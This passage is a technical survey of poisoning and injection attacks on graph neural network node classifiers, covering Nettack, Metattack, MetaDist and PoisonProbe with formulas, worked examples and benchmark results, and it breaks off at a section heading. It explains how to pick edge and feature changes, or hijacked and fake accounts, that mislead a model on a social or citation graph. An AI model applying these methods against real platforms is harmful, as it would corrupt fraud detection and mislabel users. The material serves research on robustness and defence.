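# Indirect and injection-based poisoning attacks on node classification in graph neural networks

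## How a node's label can be changed through its neighbours

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes, the edges that join them, and a list of features for each node. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words occur in each paper. In a social graph, the nodes are accounts and the edges are friendships. Node classification means giving every node a label, such as a paper's topic or a customer's type, when only a few nodes already have one. A GNN does this by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. This works because papers on the same topic tend to cite each other and friends tend to be alike, a pattern called homophily.

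If an account's label depends partly on the accounts around it, an attacker who controls those accounts has some control over the label. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. In its example, a fraudster hijacks a few accounts and manipulates them to force a wrong prediction for another account, the target node, which the fraudster cannot change directly. Attacks in later work also use fake accounts, forged papers and manipulated friend suggestions.

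### The graph convolutional network

The standard victim in these experiments is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. With two layers its formula is

Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W₀ ) W₁ )

X is the table of features, with one row per node and one column per feature. Â holds the edges, and its entry for nodes i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if an edge joins them and zero otherwise. Here d is a node's number of neighbours plus one, because the model treats each node as its own neighbour so that it keeps some of its own features. Multiplying X by Â replaces each node's features with a weighted sum over itself and its neighbours, in which neighbours with many connections count for less.

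W₀ is a table of learned weights that turns the combined features into a smaller set of hidden values, 16 per node in Kipf and Welling's experiments on citation networks. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second Â mixes the hidden values among neighbours again, W₁ turns the result into one score per class, and softmax rescales the scores into probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

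Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ to raise the probability of the correct class at the labelled nodes. The loss has terms only for labelled nodes, but the features of unlabelled nodes also affect it, because the model includes them in the sums it computes for nearby labelled nodes.

Each layer of a GCN multiplies by Â once, which brings in features from one step further away, so an m-layer network's prediction for a node depends only on features at most m steps from it. (A new edge has a faint effect from one step beyond that, since it raises the degree of the node it touches and so lowers that node's weight.) Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested this limit by altering the features of a single node and counting how often a target at a given distance took on a class chosen in advance. Takahashi drew the targets at random,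 whether or not the model had classified them correctly beforehand. On the citation graph Cora-ML, the attack on a two-layer GCN succeeded in every trial from one step away, in 92% from two steps and in none from three. With a third layer, it succeeded from three steps in 54% of trials. On a second graph, Citeseer, the attack on the two-layer model succeeded in 8% of trials from three steps. The altered features can't affect a two-layer model's prediction from that distance, so something else in the set-up must account for this result.

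Attackers often work with a simpler version of the formula. Without the ReLU, the two weight tables merge into one table W, and the class scores are just Â²XW. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, found that this simplification costs no accuracy in many applications. It also makes the effect of any change easy to read off. As Zügner and colleagues derive, changing feature i of node u shifts the target's balance between a wrong class and the right one by

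[Â²]ₜᵤ × (Wᵢ,wrong − Wᵢ,right)

The first factor is how much weight node u has in the prediction for the target t, which depends on the edges. The second is how strongly the feature favours the wrong class, as learned in training. An attacker wants both to be large, but the first is zero for any node more than two steps from t.

The same three small citation graphs appear throughout this literature. On each one, Kipf and Welling trained with 20 labelled papers per class and compared the GCN with the same network without Â, which classifies a paper using only its own words.

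| Graph | Papers | Citation links | Classes | Features | Labelled papers | Accuracy from words alone | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 140 | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 120 | 46.5% | 70.3% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 60 | 71.4% | 79.0% |

Using the links raises accuracy by 26 percentage points on Cora and by fewer than eight on PubMed. A defender who ignored the links would stop every attack that leaves the target's own features unchanged, but would lose those gains in accuracy.

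Attack papers usually keep only the largest connected part of each graph in the table and label 10% of the nodes for training, so two success rates "on Cora" may come from different graphs with different amounts of supervision. All three graphs are also much smaller than a real social network.

### A worked example

In a simplified model with fixed weights, each node has one feature, and each of two rounds replaces a node's value with the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values. The model classifies the target node t correctly if t's final value is positive. t has two neighbours, a and b, with no other edges. All three nodes have feature 1, so t ends at 1 and the model classifies it correctly.

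Now an attacker adds a node with feature x and attaches it to t. After the first round, t has the value (3 + x)/4, the new node has (1 + x)/2, and a and b still have 1. The second round averages these four values, so t's value becomes 0.8125 + 0.1875x. The label flips when x is below −4.33.

Suppose the attacker cannot attach the fake node to t and attaches it to a instead. After the first round, a holds (2 + x)/3, while t and b hold 1. After the second round, t holds 0.8889 + 0.1111x, so its label flips only if x is below −8. The fake node's feature therefore has to be almost twice as extreme as when the node is attached directly to t. With one fake node on a and another on b, the label flips below −3.5, a less extreme value than a single node attached to t needs. Direct attachment is still more effective for the same number of nodes, since two fake nodes attached to t would flip its label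 below about −2.57. A fake node with no connections has no effect, whatever its feature.

These coefficients follow a general rule from *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018). A node's influence on t equals the chance that a two-step random walk from t ends on that node, where each step chooses with equal probability among the current node and its neighbours. If the fake node is attached to t, the walk can stay at t and then move to the fake node (1/4 × 1/4), or move to the fake node and stay there (1/4 × 1/2), which gives a total of 0.1875. If the fake node is attached to a, the walk can reach it only through a (1/3 × 1/3), which gives 0.1111. The rule is exact for plain averaging. For a GCN with averaging and ReLUs, Xu and colleagues prove it only in expectation, assuming that every path through the network is equally likely to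 be active.

The random walk also shows why high-degree nodes are hard to attack. If a target has a hundred neighbours, the walker's first step has only about a 1% chance of landing on any given one. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) notes that high-degree nodes are typically more resistant, and that the usual way of choosing targets includes too few of them.

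A feature of −4.33 would be conspicuous in a graph full of ones, and experimenters generally forbid such values. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) keeps every injected feature between the lowest and highest values already in the graph. If that range were −1 to 1 here, one fake node attached to t could push the result no lower than 0.625. Real attacks succeed within such limits partly because the attacker can set hundreds of features on a fake node instead of one, and partly because many real targets start much closer to the decision boundary. The usual measure of that closeness is the classification margin, the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class.

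All these thresholds are for fixed weights. If the operator trained the model on the graph with the fake nodes in it, the weights would change, and the label could flip at a less extreme x or fail to flip at −8.

### Before training or after it

A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so that the model learns from the altered version, whereas an evasion attack changes the graph after training and leaves the model's weights as they are. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) treats both as the problem of finding the altered graph on which the trained model does worst at the targets. The model is trained on the clean graph in evasion and on the altered graph in poisoning. Poisoning is harder to plan because every candidate change implies a new round of training. Researchers call this bi-level optimisation, one optimisation inside another.

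A paper's terms do not reliably show whether its attack is poisoning or evasion. Takahashi writes of "poisoning" a node but attacks a model that is already trained, which this report calls evasion.

In most of machine learning, poisoning requires access to the training data, and the examples to classify arrive later. Node classification is often transductive, meaning that the nodes to be classified are present during training, with their features and edges. On Cora, for example, the whole graph is available from the start, including the unlabelled papers, and the task is to fill in the missing labels. Anyone who alters an unlabelled node therefore alters the training data without changing any labels. In *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020) add fake nodes only among the unlabelled ones and then retrain the model. Such a node can affect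 the learned weights only if it is close enough to a labelled node to be included in that node's sums, so an unlabelled node with no edges is harmless here too, as in the example above.

Zügner and colleagues concluded that evasion is unrealistic in this setting because the operator has to train on the manipulated graph anyway. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) identified another problem with testing evasion there. If a model trains on the whole clean graph and the test graph differs only by the attacker's changes, a defence can store the clean graph and use it in place of the attacked one. This defence is perfectly robust but useless for new nodes. Gosch and colleagues showed that something close to this happens in practice. On Cora, they trained a flexible GNN on perturbed graphs, together with labels guessed from the clean graph, and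 its accuracy barely changed under severe attack. The model had in effect memorised which features went with which guessed label and stopped using the edges. They recommend inductive tests instead, in which the nodes to classify are absent from training.

Chen and colleagues also favour inductive tests, but they prefer evasion to poisoning. They argue that nobody has a good definition of an unnoticeable change to a graph, and that a defender who has only a poisoned graph has nothing to compare it with. The defender can't rely on training accuracy to detect poisoning either, since a GCN that Chen and colleagues trained on Cora with entirely random labels still reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training nodes. With evasion, the defender at least has a clean training graph to check new arrivals against. Much of the injection literature also favours evasion, including the recent *JANUS* (2025).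 A platform that periodically retrains its model on a growing graph is exposed to evasion until the next retraining and to poisoning from then on.

Ngo and colleagues measured how much the timing of a change matters by scoring each altered graph twice, first with the original model (evasion) and then with one retrained on the altered graph (poisoning). They counted only targets that the model had classified correctly before the change. On Cora, with one change allowed per target, the attack of Zügner and colleagues made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of targets by evasion and 33.5% by poisoning. The other six attacks in the comparison also did slightly better after retraining, so retraining on the altered graph did not remove their effect. Some of the increase may not be due to the attacks, because retraining from a new random start can change the prediction for a borderline node, and a fifth of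 the targets were chosen for their narrow margins.

### Changing what is there, adding to it, and three senses of "indirect"

A modification attack adds or removes edges between existing nodes, or alters their features. An injection attack leaves the existing edges and features unchanged and adds new nodes with their own features and edges. The two differ mainly in the access they require. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) points out that modification requires permission to change records that belong to other people or to the platform. On most social sites, however, anyone can register an account. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe attackers who open new accounts on Twitter or Weibo and then follow existing users or comment on the same posts.

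Either kind of attack can be direct or indirect, and authors use "indirect" in three ways that are easy to confuse.

The oldest use of "indirect" is for modification attacks. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can manipulate. They call an attack direct if the target is the only attacker node, and an influencer attack if the target is not an attacker node, since the change then reaches it only through other nodes. Takahashi's attack, which alters a node two steps from the target, is indirect in this sense. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) still uses the term this way, for altering the readings of influencer sensors to mislead a model about another sensor.

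Wang and colleagues call an injection attack direct if the fake node links to the target and indirect if it links only to other nodes. They expect indirect attacks to be harder for defenders to detect. The values −4.33 and −8 in the worked example differ because one attack is direct and the other indirect.

The third sense concerns who creates the link. Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka (2025), in *LiSA*, object that most injection research lets the attacker connect fake nodes to targets at will. This is reasonable in a citation graph, where a forged paper can cite any other, but a friend request needs the other person's consent, and the attack has no effect if no request is accepted. In *LiSA*, the attacker cannot link fake nodes to the existing graph. Instead, the attacker designs them so that a link recommender, the model that suggests new connections on a site, proposes them to the target, who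 then accepts. The fake node is then a neighbour of the target, so an attack that is indirect in the third sense becomes direct in the second.

The attacker's disadvantage differs among the three senses. In the first two, the change starts at a distance from the target, and averaging dilutes it along the way. In the third, the attacker cannot be sure that the link will ever form. We can therefore infer little about the others from a success rate for one.

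### What the attacker knows and may spend

Jin and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the victim model's weights. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the weights. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels, and can only look at the graph and query the model for its outputs.

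A grey-box attacker usually trains a surrogate model on the same data, plans changes that fool it, and relies on the same changes fooling the victim model. Zügner and colleagues use the linear form Â²XW as their surrogate. Wu and colleagues found that this form often matches a full GCN in accuracy, which gives some reason to expect the changes to carry over, although two models with equal accuracy may fail on different nodes.

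Here too, terminology varies between papers. Chen and colleagues call their setting black-box, although the attacker has the graph and the training labels. Zhang and colleagues do much the same with a limited set of labels, and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* also classes attacks that use a surrogate as black-box. All of these are grey-box under the definitions of Jin and colleagues. The difference matters when judging how realistic an attack is, because a "black-box" result in this literature often assumes that the attacker has the entire graph with every node's features, which an outsider to a social network would rarely have.

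The last part of a threat model is the budget, which limits what the attacker may add or change. For modification, Zügner and colleagues cap the total number of edges added or removed and feature entries altered. For injection, Chen and colleagues cap the number of new nodes and the number of edges each may have, while Wang and colleagues cap the number of new nodes and the total number of new edges, with 10 nodes and 20 edges per target in one of their comparisons. These budgets are hard to compare, because a budget of one lets a modification attacker change a single edge but, under Chen and colleagues' rules, lets an injection attacker add a node and choose several edges and all of its features.

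## Editing the edges of an existing graph: Nettack and Metattack

Nettack and Metattack change the links between nodes that are already in the graph, and many later papers compare their own attacks with one or both. Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, targets one chosen node. Metattack, introduced a year later, lowers the model's accuracy across the whole graph. Both are poisoning attacks because the victim model trains on the altered graph. More recently, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) uses both to poison language models that take a graph as part of their input, and *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tests a defence against the same kind of whole-graph attack as Metattack.

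### How Nettack chooses its changes

The attacker wants the graph within the budget on which a newly trained GCN scores some wrong class furthest above the target's original class. Finding it exactly would require training a new model for every candidate graph. Nettack avoids this by training the linear surrogate Â²XW once, on the clean graph, and keeping W fixed during the search. The attacker therefore chooses changes as if for an evasion attack and relies on them still working after the victim trains on the modified graph.

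Nettack searches greedily. It computes the surrogate's margin in favor of the wrong class after each permitted edge or feature change, makes the change that gives the largest margin, and repeats the process on the altered graph until the budget runs out. Feature changes are easy to score with the two-factor formula given earlier. Edge changes are harder to score because each one alters the degrees of its two endpoints, and therefore several entries of Â². Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time, and only the entries for nodes within two steps of the target matter.

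These scores are exact for the surrogate. Gradients are a less reliable shortcut because they estimate the effect of an infinitesimal change, and an edge can only be present or absent. When Zügner and colleagues compared the gradient for an edge with the real effect of changing it, the two sometimes had opposite signs.

A budget alone does not keep an attack inconspicuous, so Nettack also rejects any change that fails either of two tests. The test for edges uses the degree of each node, meaning its number of neighbours. In many networks, degrees roughly follow a power law, with many nodes of low degree and a few of very high degree. Nettack fits one power law to the degrees of the original and altered graphs together, then a separate one to each graph, and allows the change only if the separate fits are barely better than the joint one. This threshold is so strict that two samples drawn from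 the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time.

The other test concerns features, which on Cora-ML are the words in a paper's abstract. Nettack may delete any word, but it may add one only if it has appeared elsewhere with enough of the words already in the paper. Zügner and colleagues imagine a random walker that starts at one of the paper's words and steps to a word that has occurred with it. The walker's probability of landing on the new word must be more than half the highest probability possible for any word. Without this test, the words that Nettack changed most often in papers on neural networks included "david", which had never occurred in that class. With the test, they included "probabilistic" and "bayesian".

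Neither test checks whether the two ends of a new edge resemble each other. Defenders later made use of that gap.

### Direct and influencer success rates

Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack in direct mode and in influencer mode. In influencer mode, the attacker controlled five randomly chosen neighbours of the target and made every change through them. Both modes allowed as many changes as the target's degree plus two, or about eight for an average node on Cora-ML. For each of five random splits, they chose 40 targets that the surrogate had classified correctly: the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest and twenty at random.

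The table gives the share of targets that a GCN misclassified after training on the altered graph. This share includes targets the GCN would have misclassified anyway, and the first row shows how many those were. PolBlogs is a graph of 1,222 political blogs in two classes, with links but no features.

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10% | 12% | 7% |
| Nettack, direct | 99% | 98% | 94% |
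| Random edges attached to the target | 39% | 40% | 64% |
| Nettack, influencer | 33% | 38% | 14% |

Direct editing hardly ever failed. The influencer mode raised the share of misclassified targets by 23 percentage points on Cora-ML, 26 on Citeseer and only 7 on PolBlogs. On all three graphs, linking the target to random nodes from other classes did more damage than the influencer mode's planned changes to neighbouring nodes. PolBlogs is probably the hardest case because its blogs have 27 neighbours on average, so five of them make up only a small part of what the GCN averages over. The influencer attack could even backfire there. DeepWalk, an older method that learns only from links, classified 63% of the PolBlogs targets correctly before the attack and 91% after it.

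Both modes also worked as evasion attacks, with the GCN's weights kept fixed. Apart from strength, the modes differed mainly in how much the attacker had to know. A direct attack still did significant harm when the attacker saw only the tenth of the graph nearest the target, while an influencer attacker had to see about three quarters of the graph and make more changes.

The figure of 99% is partly due to the large budget. A target with a hundred neighbours gets 102 changes, enough for the new neighbours to outnumber the old, and 95% of targets with at least a hundred neighbours were misclassified. Ngo and colleagues measured the 33.5% on Cora given earlier with a single change per target, and chose ten of their fifty targets for their high degree. The two experiments differ in other ways, but changing one edge is clearly a much weaker attack than adding enough neighbours to outnumber the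 existing ones.

### The bi-level problem

Nettack ignores the effect of its changes on training. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, put that effect at the centre of the attack that later papers call Metattack. They wrote the attacker's problem as

minimise L_atk( f_θ*(Ĝ) ) over Ĝ in Φ(G), where θ* = argmin_θ L_train( f_θ(Ĝ) )

Here G is the clean graph, Φ(G) is the set of altered graphs that the attacker may produce, and f is the model, with weights θ. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds the weights θ* that best fit the labelled nodes of the altered graph Ĝ. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses Ĝ so that the trained model performs badly.

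The attacker wants to raise the loss on the unlabelled nodes but does not have their labels. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes. Meta-Train raises the loss on the labelled nodes, on the theory that a model that can't fit its training data will also fail elsewhere. Meta-Self first trains a surrogate on the clean graph, treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as their labels, and raises the loss on those nodes. Meta-Self was stronger on average when the attacker could change 5% of the edges.

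Trying every combination is hopeless, since the number of possible attacks grows as N^(2Δ) for N nodes and Δ changes. Metattack instead treats the table of edges A as a setting of the training procedure, like a learning rate, and asks how the final loss would respond if one entry of A moved slightly. The answer is the meta-gradient. To get it, the attacker trains the surrogate by gradient descent, keeps a record of every step and differentiates back through all of them. With learning rate α, each training step is

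θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α ∇_θ L_train( f_θ(t)(A) )

Every set of weights depends on A, both directly and through the weights before it. If L is the loss that the attacker wants to raise after T steps, then by the chain rule

∇meta = ∇_f L · [ ∇_A f_θ(T) + ∇_θ f_θ(T) · ∇_A θ(T) ]

∇_A θ(t+1) = ∇_A θ(t) − α ∇_A ∇_θ L_train( f_θ(t)(A) )

The first term in the brackets is the effect of an edge on the predictions when the weights stay fixed. The second is the edge's effect on the weights, which the last line accumulates step by step.

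A toy model illustrates the second term. It has one weight w, scores each node as w times the average feature around that node, and predicts class +1 when the score is positive. A labelled node and an unlabelled node are far apart in the graph, but both belong to class +1 and have an average of 1. Training starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient step, with learning rate 0.5, on the loss ½(ws − 1)², where s is the labelled node's average. This gives w = 0.5s = 0.5, so the unlabelled node scores 0.5 and the model classifies it correctly.

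Now the attacker links the labelled node to one with a strongly negative feature, and s drops to −0.2. The same training step gives w = −0.1. The unlabelled node scores −0.1 and gets the wrong label, although nothing near it has changed. If w had stayed at 0.5, the new edge would not have affected it. The two-step limit on a two-layer GCN therefore holds only for fixed weights, because an edge that alters the weights during training can change the predicted label of a node anywhere in the graph.

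Zügner and Günnemann found the same pattern on Cora-ML after changing 25% of the edges. A model trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one, so the changes would have made a poor evasion attack. A model trained on the poisoned graph was only 52% accurate on the clean graph.

### The greedy loop and its cost

A gradient can recommend raising an entry of A that is already 1, which is impossible. Metattack therefore scores each pair of nodes u and v as

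S(u,v) = ∇meta(u,v) · (1 − 2A(u,v))

The factor in brackets is +1 where there is no edge and −1 where there is one. A high score thus means either that adding a missing edge should raise the loss or that removing an existing one should. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate from a new random start on the current graph, for 100 steps in the main experiments.
2. Compute the meta-gradient and the score of every pair.
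3. Add or remove the edge with the highest score, provided that the graph still passes Nettack's degree test and no node loses its last edge.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Metattack again uses the linear surrogate Â²XW, but keeps the softmax. Unlike Nettack, it accounts for training, but it estimates the effect of changing an edge from the effect of an infinitesimal change, whereas Nettack computes it directly. Zügner and colleagues had found such estimates unreliable a year earlier.

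The time needed to calculate each change grows as T·N², and memory grows as N² plus the stored weights from all T training steps. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the edges requires 399 rounds and about 40,000 training steps. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit for an ordinary graphics card at roughly 20,000 nodes.

The remedy that needs the least computation is a first-order approximation, which trains the surrogate as usual and then differentiates the loss with the final weights treated as constants. This drops the term ∇_A θ(T) and makes the attack much weaker. With 5% of the edges changed on Cora-ML, the approximation raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 16.6% to 17.2%, while Meta-Self raised it to 24.5%. A better compromise adds up the gradients from every training step, still treating each set of weights as constant. It doesn't need to store the training history, and its variants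 reached 20.7% and 21.8%. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (2023) instead optimises all edges together as continuous values and replaces the long training record with a single fine-tuning step.

### How much damage for how many edges

Jin and colleagues reran Metattack with larger budgets. The table combines their results with those of Zügner and Günnemann for Meta-Self. Each figure is the percentage of nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on the altered graph, including those it misclassified without any attack (the 0% column).

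| Graph and source | 0% of edges changed | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, Zügner and Günnemann | 16.6 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 | – | – | – |
| Cora, Jin and colleagues | 16.9 | – | 23.3 | 34.4 | 45.1 | 51.3 | 61.6 |
| Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann | 28.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 38.6 | – | – | – |
| Citeseer, Jin and colleagues | 25.5 | – | 27.4 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 49.4 | 55.7 |
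| PolBlogs, Zügner and Günnemann | 6.4 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 26.1 | – | – | – |
| PolBlogs, Jin and colleagues | 4.2 | – | 26.1 | 27.9 | 32.3 | 37.7 | 47.0 |

With 1% of the edges changed (80 edges on Cora-ML), the attack's effect on the two citation graphs is within the margin of error. At 5% on Citeseer, the GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignores the links. At 25% on PolBlogs, it did little better than random guessing between the two classes.

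Most of the changes are additions. With a 5% budget on Cora, Jin and colleagues counted 226 new edges and 27 deletions. On Cora-ML, 71% of all Meta-Self's changes linked papers on different topics, as one would expect from an attack on a model that relies on homophily. But this alone does not explain the damage, because a baseline called DICE, which knows every true label and randomly adds edges between classes and removes edges within them, reached only 18.0% misclassification at 5%. Zügner and Günnemann left open why their own edges were so much more damaging.

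Many of those edges are easy to filter out. Before training, Jin and colleagues deleted every edge between papers with too few words in common. With 25% of the edges changed, this raised accuracy from 38% to 65% on Cora and from 44% to 73% on Citeseer, where a GCN on the clean graph reached 75%. However, the attacker in these tests did not try to evade the filter, and the method does not work on graphs without node features, such as PolBlogs.

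### Why the changes cluster around labelled nodes

Where Metattack changes edges partly answers the question that Zügner and Günnemann left open. In *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) sorted Metattack's changes on Citeseer by whether the nodes at each end had labels. Of the 182.5 changes in an average run, 4.5 involved two labelled nodes, 177.5 involved one labelled and one unlabelled node, and 0.5 involved two unlabelled nodes. Only a tenth of the nodes had labels, so about 81% of all possible pairs consist of two unlabelled nodes.

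The toy model above shows why this happens. An edge changes the weights only through the training loss, which has terms only for labelled nodes. An edge between two unlabelled nodes is usually too far from any labelled node to have much influence. Yoon and colleagues confirmed this by showing that more of the changes fell between unlabelled nodes when they either froze the surrogate's weights or gave it more labelled nodes.

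They regard the pattern as a bias that makes the attack miss good edges. Their version, Metacon, adds a second training loss for the surrogate on unlabelled nodes. Metacon makes a copy of the graph with some edges randomly dropped, and the loss is lower when the surrogate gives a node similar predictions in both versions and gives different nodes different predictions. This lets edges between unlabelled nodes influence the weights too. On Cora, Metattack used 5.5 gigabytes of memory, while Metacon's two variants used 6.3 and 22.4.

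With 5% of the edges changed, the less computationally demanding variant lowered a GCN's accuracy slightly more than Metattack did, to 75.3% against 76.9% on Cora and 63.9% against 65.9% on Citeseer. On Cora-ML the difference was within the noise. Freezing the weights also removes much of the bias, but Yoon and colleagues found that it makes the attack much weaker. The concentration around labelled nodes seems to be largely how Metattack does its damage, and only partly a flaw.

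Metattack also does not scale easily. To run it on Reddit, a graph of 231,443 nodes, Yoon and colleagues had to cut the graph into pieces of at most 3,000 nodes. Changing 0.05% of the edges, or about 5,800, lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 95.0% with Metattack and to 94.9% with Metacon.

### A different attack loss and a teacher model

*Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) found a larger improvement from changing the loss that the attacker tries to raise. Metattack uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The gradient of this loss at a node has size 2(1 − q), where q is the probability that the surrogate gives to the supposedly correct class. A node with q = 0.05 is already misclassified, yet it gets a weight of 1.9, while an undecided node with q = 0.5 gets 1.0. Metattack thus uses part of its budget on nodes that are already misclassified. An earlier attack, GraD, replaced cross-entropy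 with the probability itself, whose gradient has size 2q(1 − q). The weights become 0.095 and 0.5, so the attack concentrates on undecided nodes.

Peng and Xu's attack, MetaDist, compares two surrogates. A "student" trains on the current altered graph and gives class probabilities q for each unlabelled node. A "teacher", trained beforehand on the clean graph, gives probabilities p. The attacker raises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of q·log(q/p), which is large when the student assigns high probability to a class that the teacher rates as unlikely. Like GraD's loss, it has a small gradient at nodes the student already classifies confidently, whether correctly or not. Peng and Xu stress that its gradients were more than ten times as large as GraD's on Cora. Larger gradients alone can't explain a better attack, since multiplying every edge's score by ten doesn't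 change which edge ranks first. A more convincing difference is that MetaDist's errors were mostly confident, while many of GraD's lay close to the decision boundary.

The teacher's predictions replace the labels that Metattack guesses only once, on the clean graph. After each edge change, the teacher takes one small training step using the student's latest gradient, then makes new predictions on the altered graph. If it retrained fully, it would become identical to the student, leaving no divergence for the attack to increase.

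With 5% of the edges changed, a GCN's accuracy fell as follows in Peng and Xu's tests, all of them poisoning:

| Graph | No attack | Metattack (Meta-Self) | Metacon, better variant | GraD | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.8% | 75.2% | 76.8% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Citeseer | 72.1% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 60.5% | 57.6% |
| PolBlogs | 95.2% | 77.6% | 74.0% | 74.4% | 68.1% |
| Cora-ML | 85.6% | 80.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 73.8% |

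Most of the improvement comes from the new loss. When Peng and Xu kept the teacher but used the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which swaps the roles of p and q, accuracy on Cora was 75.0%, about the same as with Metattack. When they kept the new loss but left the teacher unchanged after its first training, accuracy was 68.4%. Revising the teacher's guesses mattered more on Citeseer and PolBlogs, where it made a difference of about four points. An older result also suggests that wrong guesses were not what mainly limited Metattack against a GCN. Zügner and Günnemann gave their attack the true label of every node, and at a budget of 10% this added at most three points to the GCN's misclassification rate on their three main graphs, compared with up to seven for DeepWalk.

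These rankings depend on the set-up. In Peng and Xu's tests, Metacon was slightly less effective than Metattack on Cora, whereas Yoon and colleagues had found the reverse. GraD's result on the same graph differs by seven points between the two papers. MetaDist's edges also do less harm to a model unlike the surrogate. On Cora, they lowered the accuracy of a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, by 5.8 points, compared with 15.5 for a GCN.

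### Write access to other people's edges

All these attacks assume that the attacker can add or delete almost any edge. Someone with write access to the operator's database could do that, but few outsiders could. *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026) notes that changing edges may require account permissions or other users' cooperation, and that the changes may be immediately visible, so its attacker edits only text. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* adds that changes across a whole graph can easily trigger a platform's alarms.

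Direct Nettack needs the least access of the attacks that work reliably. Someone who owns the target account can edit its profile and remove its friends, but each new friend has to accept. If the target belongs to someone else, the attacker has to take over that account or persuade its owner. The influencer mode better fits a fraudster with a few hijacked accounts, but it left two thirds of the Cora-ML targets correctly classified, even when the attacker controlled five of each target's neighbours.

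Metattack needs far more control over the graph. On Cora, the attacker would have to add 226 citations to existing papers and delete 27 others. On a social network, the attacker would need control over one or both ends of hundreds of friendships. By Yoon and colleagues' count, nearly all of these would involve a labelled account, which the operator has often already looked at. An attacker who can only register new accounts can't make any of these changes, which is why Wang and colleagues adapted both attacks to injected nodes.

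## Altering one node several steps from the target: PoisonProbe

PoisonProbe requires far less access than Nettack or Metattack, because the attacker edits the features of one existing node and changes no edges. Takahashi presented the attack at a conference in December 2019 and published the full version in 2020. On a social network, an attacker who hijacks one account could target a friend of a friend, whom the account's owner may never have heard of. Takahashi also mentions sensor networks, where the links are fixed but an attacker could falsify one sensor's readings.

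Despite its name, PoisonProbe is an evasion attack, because its objective holds the trained model's weights fixed. Takahashi did not test whether the model would still predict the wrong label after retraining. The attacker needs the model's weights, or a close copy of the model, to compute gradients.

### The objective and the search

Let x be the hijacked node's original features, x′ its altered features, and Zₖ the target's score for class k before the softmax. The attacker picks a class c in advance and minimises

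‖x′ − x‖₂ + λ · max(0, maxₖ≠c Zₖ − Z_c)

The first term is the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared feature changes. The second is the margin by which class c trails the target's highest-scoring other class, and it falls to zero once c takes the lead. λ sets the weight on success relative to keeping the change small. The design comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which looks for an input similar to the original that a network puts in a chosen class. PoisonProbe instead alters one node to get a different node mislabeled.

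Ordinary gradient descent could push a feature below 0 or above 1, where it would no longer be valid. PoisonProbe avoids this by optimising a different variable, w, and setting

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ stays between 0 and 1 for any w. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98.

The search for λ starts at 1, with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of a billion. For each λ, PoisonProbe takes up to 1,000 gradient steps and records the smallest successful change. If it finds a successful change, the current λ becomes the upper limit. Otherwise, the current λ becomes the lower limit. The next λ is the midpoint of the two limits, and the search ends after nine rounds.

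These settings make the search very coarse. If λ = 1 fails, the next value is 500 million, and even if every later round succeeds, the ninth value is about 3.9 million. At such values the first term hardly matters, so on difficult targets PoisonProbe probably returns larger changes than necessary. The published pseudocode can't be exactly what Takahashi ran, because it counts an attack as successful only if the second term is below zero, which the formula makes impossible.

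### Choosing the node to alter

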